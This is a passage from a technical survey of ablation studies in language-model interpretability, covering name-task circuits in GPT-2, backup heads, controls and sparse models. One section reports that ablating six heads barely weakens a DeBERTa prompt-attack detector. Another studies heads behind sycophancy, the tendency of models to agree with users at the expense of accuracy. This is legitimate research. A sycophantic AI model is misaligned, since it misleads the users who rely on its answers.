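| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit outperformed the full model on the new prompts, but this was an artefact of the test. The circuit includes the connections that carry information about the second "John" to the duplicate token heads, but not the matching connections for the second "Mary". Ablating everything outside the circuit therefore removed the signal that "Mary" was repeated, leaving "John" as the only name to discard.

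When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the new prompts, they found the same 26 heads. Only the connections differed. The original circuit had 110, and each extra mention of "Mary" added ten more. The two new circuits shared 92% and 85% of their connections with the original.

This is encouraging for knockouts of whole heads, which also cut any new connections through them. A knockout that cuts only particular connections, or ablates heads only at particular tokens, could miss the new connections. But Nainani and colleagues ran the circuit with everything else ablated, so their results do not show whether ablating the 26 heads removes the behaviour on the new prompts. The new circuits also reproduced only 77% and 78% of the model's logit difference, so other parts of the model may also contribute.

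The order of the names also mattered. With two mentions of "Mary", the full model's logit difference was 2.83 when "Mary" came first and 1.20 when "John" came first. Gong and colleagues always put the correct name first, so a knockout set that passed on their prompts would still need testing in the other order.

Each format needs its own intact score and floor. Suppose a knockout leaves a logit difference of 0.3 in every prompt format, and the floor is zero. Its removal score is 0.91 on the original prompts but 0.76 on prompts that mention "Mary" three times, so the same set passes in one format and fails in the other.

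Prompt length can also matter. Gao and Gao used prompts with twelve examples to fit a formula for how strongly each reader head attends to the matching labels. The formula predicted attention fairly well on prompts with one example per class, but on prompts with eighteen examples it overestimated attention for more than 90% of heads.

### Test whether information about the task survives

Even when the average score after a knockout is at the floor, the model may still do well on some prompts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* includes an independence test that can detect some of these cases. It checks whether the intact model's score on each prompt is related to the score after the circuit is knocked out. If the knockout has removed everything the model uses to do the task, the two scores should be independent across prompts.

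The test uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which can detect any kind of relationship between the two scores, not only linear ones. It shuffles the intact scores among the prompts many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a stronger relationship than the real pairing, so a small p-value is evidence that some information survives.

| Circuit | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|
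| Name task, GPT-2 small | 0.01 | Fails |
| Choosing a later year, GPT-2 small | Below 0.001 | Fails |
| Python documentation, four-layer model | 0.01 | Fails |
| Induction, two-layer model | 0.67 | Passes |
| Two circuits built by hand | 1.00 | Pass |

The failure on the name task suggests that the 26-head circuit does not contain everything GPT-2 small uses for the task. But the two scores could also be related because of a bias towards particular names. If the model favours "Mary" over "John" whatever the sentence says, that preference will affect both scores, even when the ablated model can't identify the right name. Averaging each pair of names over both roles before running the test would remove this bias.

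A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. It means only that the test found no relationship, which is more likely with few prompts. The induction data had only 40 sequences. The researchers did not study how often the test misses a real relationship.

The same paper compares each knockout with knockouts of 100 random circuits of the same size. Knocking out each of the four circuits from trained models did significantly more damage than knocking out random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could include any connection, the Python circuit no longer passed the test. An incomplete set can easily pass, because the test shows only that a circuit matters more than a random one.

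Damage alone is also a poor measure of completeness. In GPT-2 small, when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, knocking out the circuit for either task changed the scores more than knocking out the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation. Removing the 26 heads produced a similar overshoot, with a removal score of 1.29 that went past the floor for the whole pool.

### What a guarantee would require

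All of these tests use samples of prompts. Hadad and colleagues instead use a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output for every input in a continuous range. On four image-recognition tasks, they first found circuits by the usual method of checking sampled inputs. Depending on the task, only 10% to 47% of those circuits stayed close to the full network for every small change to the image. They also tested circuits found by replacing the values of removed components with zero or the mean. Only 33% to 63% of these stayed close when the replacement values could vary.

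Circuits that the verifier approved at each step always met the requirement, and most were only slightly larger. But finding one took between 3 and 90 minutes on average, compared with less than a second without the verifier, even though the networks were small. Verifiers cannot yet handle large language models. A range of slightly different pixel values also has no obvious equivalent for sentences, because rewording a sentence changes the input in discrete steps. In principle, the same approach could prove that a score stays near its floor after a knockout, but Hadad and colleagues certified only circuits. For language models, a claim that a knockout set is complete still rests on failed attempts to find a counterexample.

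### Compare the set with matched random sets

Ablating enough of any model will stop it from doing a task. To tell whether ablating a knockout set removes the circuit or just damages the model generally, the researcher compares it with ablating random sets that have the same number and types of components in the same layers. The layers matter because ablating early components usually disturbs more of the model than ablating late ones.

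Gao and Gao's controls changed how they interpreted several groups of heads. Ablating 24 "brakes", heads that oppose the most recent label, raised the score by 1.39, compared with 0.22 for random heads. But ablating six heads they had credited with writing class information into the labels had no more effect than ablating six random heads, so they describe that function as spread over about twenty heads.

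A knockout set can have a much larger effect than a random control and still be incomplete. Gao and Gao also ablated 16 heads that detect repeated labels and measured the signal that later heads use to determine whether any label has repeated. The signal fell from 18.3 to −0.3, while ablating 16 random heads moved it by at most 0.7. On prompts where no label repeats, the signal is about −21, so the ablation removed only about half of the difference. Gao and Gao do not know where the other half comes from.

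Matched controls are harder to build when the set is large. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026; not the first author of the name-task paper) grouped attention heads into communities using only the model's weights. He linked two heads if the directions one writes to the residual stream matched unusually well with the directions the other reads, then clustered the linked heads. In each of six models, he mean-ablated the community that contained most of the strongest induction heads.

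The task was to continue a sequence of 128 random tokens on its second appearance. Random tokens are unpredictable the first time, so the gain from repetition measures copying alone. The table gives the share of this gain that each ablation destroyed, with the median of five random sets for each control:

| Model | Heads in community | Community | Control matched by size and layer | Control matched by size, no shared heads |
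|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 47 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 184 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

(Above 100%, the model predicted the second copy less well than the first.)

In Pythia-2.8B, the layer-matched control destroyed 90.5% of the gain, almost as much as the community did, but the control was faulty. The community contains 43% of the model's heads and more than half of the heads in some layers, so those layers had too few other heads to match it. Wang filled the gaps with heads from the community itself, which made up 222 of the control's 443 heads. When he dropped the layer requirement and used only heads from outside the community, the control destroyed 2.9% of the gain. This second control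 rules out the number of heads as the explanation, but not which layers they are in.

GPT-Neo has the opposite problem. Ablating its layer-matched control, which shared only 2 of 32 heads with the community, destroyed 97.1% of the gain, and ablating the control with no shared heads still destroyed 63.5%. Copying in this model evidently breaks easily, so we learn little about the community from the fact that ablating it destroys all of the copying.

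In Pythia-160M, the community of 25 heads contains three of the model's five strongest induction heads. Ablating all 25 removed 86.2% of the gain, but leaving those three intact and ablating the other 22 removed 92.1%. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a floor of zero, only the smaller set would count as complete.

For the eleven name movers and backups in GPT-2 small, a layer-matched control with no shared heads is possible. Four of the eleven are in layer 9, five in layer 10 and two in layer 11. Each layer has 12 heads, so layer 10 has only seven others, including negative name mover 10.7. A control that draws five of those seven at random will include 10.7 about 71% of the time, and ablating 10.7 in the intact model raises the logit difference. The average control might therefore look harmless even if the other heads matter. Reporting the controls with and without 10.7 would reveal this.

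### Measure the damage to other tasks

Random controls show that the choice of heads matters for the target behaviour, but ablating the chosen heads may damage other behaviours just as much. Li and Subramani tested this in five models on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the name task, a multiple-choice question about colours, easy science questions, and hard science questions.

For each prompt, they used a gradient-based method to select the 10% of components with the largest estimated effects. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected on at least half of its prompts. They zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks. They then repeated the experiment with a second selection method, and with individual MLP neurons in place of heads and whole MLP blocks.

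Their specificity gap is the difference between how much accuracy on a task falls when its own circuit is ablated and how much it falls, on average, when each of the other five tasks' circuits is ablated. A gap of zero means that ablating a task's own circuit harms the task no more than ablating another task's circuit does on average.

| Parts in the circuit | Gap, first selection method | Gap, second selection method |
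|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Individual neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were therefore hardly specific, although for most tasks ablating them did more harm than ablating random sets of the same size and type. They would have passed a test that compared them only with random sets. Repeating the experiments with mean ablation led to the same conclusion.

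The circuits for different tasks largely consisted of the same parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 14 whole MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads mostly attends to the start of the text, whatever the task.

Removing the shared components from a knockout set did not generally prevent collateral damage. Li and Subramani compared pairs of circuits, using only components selected on every prompt, and ablated those that belonged to one circuit but not the other. For most tasks, this harmed the other tasks at least as much as the target. Addition was the exception, as accuracy fell by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

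These results give more reason for caution about ablating MLP blocks than about ablating attention heads. In the two Gemma models, the first selection method produced circuits that were more than 90% MLP blocks, and zeroing several of those would probably harm almost any task. Accuracy also cannot fall below zero, so if two circuits both reduce a task's accuracy to zero, the gap between them is zero even if one does much more damage. A knockout set made only of late attention heads, like the one for the name task, could be more specific, but its effect on other tasks still needs to be measured.

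Ablating neurons is more specific than ablating heads and MLP blocks, but it makes completeness harder to achieve. The neurons that recurred on at least half of a task's prompts made up only about 4% of the neurons selected on a typical prompt. For heads and MLP blocks, the figure was 78% to 89%. A knockout set built from the recurring neurons therefore omits most of the neurons the method selected on any one prompt. On the name task, zeroing the recurring neurons left accuracy unchanged.

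The result also depends on the choice of other tasks, which should include some that share a step with the target and some that don't. For the name task, continuing a repeated sequence is a good test of a set that includes induction heads, while subject–verb agreement is a better test of general damage. The net score described earlier combines these results with the removal score, but the separate figures show which abilities the knockout harmed.

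### Measure the damage to ordinary text

A handful of tasks cannot cover everything a model does, so the last test is the increase in its average prediction loss on ordinary text. Wang measured this for several parts of the community in GPT-2 small:

| Heads ablated | Copying gain destroyed | Increase in loss on ordinary text, in nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| 5 induction heads | 60.8% | 0.09 |
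| 25 other heads in the community | 72.9% | 0.31 |
| All 30 | 94.7% | 0.51 |

An increase of 0.09 in loss means that the model gives the actual next token about 9% less probability on average (a geometric mean). An increase of 0.51 means about 40% less. Knocking out the nearly complete set raised the loss on ordinary text by more than five times as much as knocking out the five obvious heads.

Some of that increase in loss comes from removing the model's ability to copy, which is the intended effect of the knockout. Ordinary text repeats words and phrases, and a model that can no longer copy from earlier in the text should predict those repetitions less well. In the name task, knocking out the backup name movers should have a similar effect, because GPT-2 small also uses them to copy names in ordinary text. Measuring the loss separately on tokens that have not appeared earlier in the passage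 would help distinguish this effect from collateral damage. If the loss rises on those tokens too, the knockout has damaged more than copying.

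## How small knockout sets fare on other behaviours and models

Ablating the three name movers in GPT-2 small lowered its logit difference by only 5% to 11%. In other models, knockouts have had effects ranging from almost nothing to a complete loss of the behaviour. Scores are accuracies unless marked otherwise:

| Behaviour and model | Ablated | Replacement | Before | After | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
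| Sums that are one too high, Gemma-2 9B | 6 heads | Outputs on ordinary sums | 86% | 0% | 6 random heads: little change |
| Choosing a person or a thing, four models | 20 connections | Values from the opposite prompt | 100% | 2–11% | Other sets of 20: at least 80% |
| Copying a sequence, five Pythia models | 3–31% of connections | Values from a scrambled prompt | 93% or more in four models | 0–0.4% | – |
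| School mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 5 heads | Zeros | – | 40.6 points lower | General benchmarks: 1.0 point lower |
| Following a misleading name, 421M encoder | 20 heads | Means | 75% | 65% | 20 random heads: 72.5% |
| Detecting prompt attacks, DeBERTa | 6 heads | – | F1 of 0.91 | F1 of 0.90–0.91 | – |
| Completing a story with "eat", sparse transformer | 11 neurons | Zeros | Probability of 0.98 | About 0.20 | 11 random neurons: almost no change |

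### Small sets of heads that do a lot of damage

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, the prompt gives Gemma-2 9B sixteen sums whose answers are all one too high, then a new sum such as 3 + 3. The model usually answers 7. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six attention heads with the outputs those heads would have had after ordinary sums, the model answered 6 every time.

Different heads among these six supply different parts of the adjustment, so they don't resemble a primary component and its backups. When the researchers added each head's output to a prompt that only required repeating a digit, one head raised the score of the next digit up, for example, and another raised the scores of all larger digits. Three weaker heads outside the set also contributed, including one that lowered the score of the original digit.

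Some of the adjustment may therefore have survived the knockout. Accuracy would still fall to zero, because the model can also do ordinary addition and answers 6 once the remaining adjustment is too weak to put 7 ahead. The logit difference between 7 and 6 would show how much of the adjustment is left. The name task has no default answer like 6, since the model must use the sentence to tell which name is right.

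In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) impaired a broader ability, mathematics, by zeroing five of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, fell by 40.6 points. Accuracy on simple arithmetic fell by 60.2 points, although they had chosen the heads using only GSM8K. Two of the five heads accounted for 35 points of the GSM8K loss, and ablating more than five brought diminishing returns.

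Another experiment in the same paper implies that much of the ability survived. Zeroing a single head in the second layer lowered the average of GSM8K and arithmetic accuracy by 81.3 points, so the intact average must have been at least 81.3%. Since arithmetic accuracy cannot exceed 100%, intact GSM8K accuracy was at least 62.6%. The model could therefore still solve at least 22% of the GSM8K problems after the five-head knockout. If the floor is zero, the removal score is at most 0.65.

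Knocking out that single head hurt mathematics performance more than knocking out the five together, but it also lowered scores on the general benchmarks by 37.9 points. Bair and colleagues call such heads universal and exclude them from their sets.

Their search ablates random groups of heads and fits a linear model that estimates each head's separate effect. It treats interactions between heads as noise, so it can underrate a backup that matters only after particular other heads have gone. They also tried two slower searches. One ranks every head once and takes the top five. The other ablates the most damaging head, tests all the remaining heads again, and repeats until it has five. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in points:

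| Task | Ranked once | Retested after each ablation |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 47.9 | 55.4 |
| Writing code | 17.0 | 20.0 |
| Swearing | 59.9 | 87.5 |
| Rhyming | 43.4 | 59.3 |

Retesting found a more damaging set on all four tasks. This would be expected if some heads compensate for others, but it could also happen because retesting avoids choosing several heads whose ablation causes the same damage. These figures cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Retesting took 5,120 model evaluations instead of 1,024.

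Some of the mathematical ability that survived Bair and colleagues' first knockout survived because their search had chosen the wrong heads, so not all of it is evidence of backups. When they gave the search 300 evaluations instead of 100, knocking out five heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by 52.4 points instead of 40.6. The results also vary with the model and the task. Knocking out five heads lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K by 60.5 points, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on a coding benchmark by only 11.7 points.

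### Cutting connections instead of heads

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) ablated connections between components. After "The bridge was inspected by the", a model should predict a noun for a person, and after "The bridge was flooded by the", a noun for a thing. The score is the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus that of several hundred nouns for things. The researchers kept only the prompt pairs that the model got right, slightly under half of the total, so the intact model's accuracy is 100% by construction.

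Researchers ranked the connections in each of four models by estimated importance, then replaced the values of the top 20 with their values on the opposite prompt. The models ranged from GPT-2 small to models with 4 billion parameters. In all four, the replacement moved the score 94% to 99% of the way to its value on the opposite prompt. None of the other sets of 20 connections they tried had nearly as large an effect.

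Preserving the behaviour took far more connections than removing it. The smallest circuit that met the faithfulness threshold had 1,342 connections in GPT-2 small and 16,806 in Llama 3.2 3B. The path rule predicts this when many components depend on the same input, because a circuit needs all of them but a knockout only has to cut the input.

The shared input here is probably the verb. One of the highest-ranked connections runs from the token embeddings to the first MLP. The paired prompts differ only in their verbs, so patching that connection makes the first MLP process "flooded" when the prompt contains "inspected". Later components then receive evidence for the wrong answer, so accuracy falls well below chance. The experiment shows that a few connections carry most of the information about the verb, but not how well the models would do if those connections carried none.

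Punzo and colleagues also looked for a backup circuit by removing the 20 connections and searching again. The best circuit they found recovered only 2% to 6% of the score. The whole model had kept only 1% to 6% with the same 20 connections patched. A circuit within that model could score much higher only if the components outside it were suppressing the answer, so the second search adds little evidence beyond the knockout. The researchers accept that the models might have more widely spread redundancy.

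*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) allows a more direct comparison of heads and connections. It covers Laya, a model that reads a text and chooses among options, each with a name and a description. To find out whether Laya relies on the names or the descriptions, Khan, P and Shaik moved each name to another option's description. A fine-tuned version chose the option with the right name and the wrong description 75% of the time on two types of question that they had kept out of their search for important heads.

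Mean-ablating the 20 most important of the model's 448 heads lowered the rate at which the model followed the misleading name to 65%, only 7.5 points below the result for random heads. Ablating 80 heads lowered it to 29%, but accuracy on normal questions fell from 90% to 42%. Leaving every head in place and blocking, in four middle layers, only the attention from each option's answer position to its own name lowered the rate to 19% and kept accuracy on normal questions at 90%.

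Blocking attention to the name works better than ablating heads because the model compares names and descriptions in the same layers. Ablating a head there removes any information it carries about both, while blocking attention to the name leaves the description available. But the block affects all 64 heads in the four layers, while the ablation covers only 20 heads, which the researchers chose by ablating them one at a time. The comparison therefore does not show that blocking 20 well-chosen connections would work better than ablating 20 heads.

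Several layers read the name. Blocking the connection in layer 16 had the largest effect of any single layer, 41 points over the full set of questions, but blocking it in all four layers had a larger effect. Other layers also do some of the reading, since blocking the connection in all 28 layers lowered the rate on the held-out questions from 19% to 2%.

Khan and colleagues also trained a version on examples with scrambled names, which taught it to rely on the descriptions. It followed the misleading name only 11% of the time, but the rate rose to 56–58% when they blocked its access to the descriptions. Training had apparently left the shortcut in place and strengthened a competing signal. A good score in the intact model can therefore hide a mechanism that affects the output again when another part of the model is disrupted.

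### Knockouts with little visible effect

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) tested a DeBERTa model that classifies prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack another AI system. They ablated six heads that seemed to dominate its decisions and ran it on 30,000 prompts. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, fell by only 0.007 to 0.015, depending on how they chose the heads. In the worst case, the model missed 273 more attacks out of roughly 10,000.

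They suggest that the model is redundant but don't test this. Another possible explanation is their selection method, which scores heads by how strongly they push the output directly and how much they contribute to the residual stream. It leaves out MLPs and can miss heads that work by steering other heads. On the name task, a score like this would rank the name movers above the S-inhibition heads.

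The chosen heads also have mixed roles. Head 11.6 was among the heads that pushed most strongly towards "attack" on some prompts and towards "harmless" on others, so ablating it can correct some decisions and spoil others. F1 counts only final decisions, so, like two-choice accuracy, it can miss a large loss of margin. The small fall in F1 could therefore reflect redundancy, a poor choice of heads, or substantial damage that F1 misses.

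Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, report interchangeable heads behind sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They prompted Gemma-2 9B to play three kinds of agreeable character, then zeroed heads and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. Zeroing the six leading heads together had only 17% to 24% of the summed effect of zeroing each one alone. Jain and colleagues conclude that the heads compensate for one another.

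If heads back each other up, ablating them together should have a larger effect than the sum of their individual effects, as it did for the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small. A joint effect smaller than the sum suggests that the behaviour needs the heads to work together, or that their effects partly cancel. For instance, if a behaviour needed all six heads equally, losing all of them would do no more damage than losing one, and the joint effect would be a sixth of the sum, or about 17%.

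Jain and colleagues measured effects with KL divergence, which grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. If two heads push the logits equally in the same direction, ablating both would have about twice the sum of their separate effects, even if neither head responded to the other's removal. The researchers found a ratio of 1.7 for one pair of heads and called it synergy, but that ratio is not clear evidence of an interaction.

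These ablations also don't show whether sycophancy survives. Zeroing the ten leading heads changed the model's predictions 1.6% to 4.4% as much as zeroing a whole layer did, but zeroing a layer disrupts much more than agreement with the user. Testing whether sycophancy was removed would require scoring the ablated model's replies for it.

### How a large set can hide redundancy

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to predict D after seeing a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C. The researchers ran an automated search for circuits 15 times per model, varying how common the words were. Removing the resulting circuit left accuracy at 0% in 69 cases. In the other six, the model got at most one of 225 prompts right.

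These circuits are large, with about 31% of all connections in the smallest model and 2.8%, or more than 2,000 connections, in the largest. A set of that size can include primary components, their backups and connections that make no difference. Removing the whole set at once gives the same 0% whether the model had one route to the answer or several.

Suppose that either of two connections, A or B, is enough to produce the behaviour, and that 98 others have no effect. Removing all 100 eliminates the behaviour, but it would also do so if only A mattered. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher has to remove smaller parts of the set.

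The Pythia results show signs of such redundancy. In the largest model, two circuits found using words of similar frequency shared only 38.5% of the connections that appeared in either. If the circuits are the same size, they share about 56% of each one's connections. Yet each could perform most of the task alone, and removing either one almost completely stopped the copying. The paper's explanation is that the model has several interchangeable routes, and small differences in the prompts determine which ones the search keeps.

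If so, the routes must depend on one another somewhere. Removing the first circuit leaves nearly half of the second in place, but that half cannot copy without the rest. A natural next step is to remove only the connections that appear in every circuit. If accuracy stayed at zero, the knockout set could be much smaller, but if it recovered, a complete knockout would have to include some of the other connections.

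Accuracy here is also top-1 accuracy, so after a result of 0% the right word could still rank second or third.

### Neurons and models trained to be sparse

Ablating neurons instead of heads allows a more precise selection, and circuits made of neurons can be small. Arora, Wu and colleagues found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control subject–verb agreement. But ablating a small set of neurons does not reliably remove a behaviour. When Li and Subramani zeroed the neurons that recurred across prompts for the name task, accuracy did not change.

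One response is to train models whose neurons have narrower roles. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. At each token, each layer keeps only the eight strongest of its 8,192 neuron activations and sets the rest to zero, which forces each neuron to specialise.

Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with probability 0.98. Keeping 11 neurons and zeroing all others preserved 95% of that probability. Of 15 further prompts, 14 reached the same level with at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12.

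Zeroing the 11 neurons left "eat" with a fifth of its original probability, which gives a completeness score of 0.2 and a removal score of 0.8 if the floor is zero. Sampling from the ablated model would still produce "eat" about one time in five. The drop looks larger in odds, which fell by a factor of roughly 200, from 49 to 1 in favour of "eat" to about 4 to 1 against. The completeness score is above a tolerance of 0.1 on the probability scale, so even in a model designed for small circuits, a sufficient circuit may not be a complete knockout set.

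Almost every neuron in this model outputs zero at any given token, which makes zero ablation unusually safe. The probability that remains after the knockout is therefore less likely to result from an unnatural replacement value. It could come from neurons outside the circuit or from the attention heads, which the knockout leaves in place.

This kind of sparsity requires a wider model. An ordinary transformer reached the same prediction loss with an eighth as many neurons. From 35 training runs, Korznikov and colleagues estimate that cutting the active neurons per layer from 64 to 8 requires a model about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss constant. Very wide and sparse models also waste capacity. In the most extreme one, 23% of the neurons almost never activated. These models are all tiny, and the same trade-off may not hold for large ones.

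Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers with sparse connections instead of sparse activations. Training forces nearly all the weights to be zero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few places. For simple tasks involving Python code, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar prediction loss, and ablating them badly damaged performance on the task. Fewer connections should also leave fewer backup routes, although the damage alone does not show that none remain. These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, which is much more than sparse activations require.

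*Circuit Condensation* reports two circuits that failed completely under mean ablation, which is a reason not to judge compact circuits by size alone. The tests measured whether the circuits were sufficient for the behaviour, not whether removing them would eliminate it. Still, a circuit that works with only one kind of replacement value is an uncertain guide to what a knockout must include.

### What makes the results hard to compare

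These results do not support ranking behaviours by redundancy. Even among connection knockouts, the sets range from well under 1% of all connections, for animacy, to almost a third in the smallest Pythia model. Intact accuracy also isn't directly comparable across the studies, because Punzo and colleagues discarded the prompts their models got wrong and the other studies mostly did not.

All three knockouts that brought accuracy close to zero used replacement values from a matched prompt, while those known to have used zeros or means left a substantial part of the behaviour in place. For animacy and copying, part of the knockouts' apparent success may come from replacement values that pointed to a wrong answer or disrupted later components.

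Comparisons within a single study are more reliable. Bair and colleagues held the model, the number of heads and the replacement value fixed, and found a more damaging set on every task when they retested after each ablation, which supports repeating the search this way. Khan and colleagues used the same questions and score for both of their knockouts. Blocking one kind of connection removed more of the shortcut than ablating 80 heads, and barely reduced normal accuracy. This supports cutting a specific connection when the same heads also carry information that the model needs.

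The studies also suggest why some small sets succeed. The 20 connections for animacy probably include an input that most of the later computation needs, and knocking out the six heads for altered sums only had to make the altered answer weaker than one the model already had. Neither condition holds for the name movers, which sit at the end of the circuit, where other heads can copy the same name. To find out how unusual GPT-2 small's backups are, researchers would need to run the same protocol on many behaviours, using neutral replacement values, a measured floor and knockout sets of increasing size.
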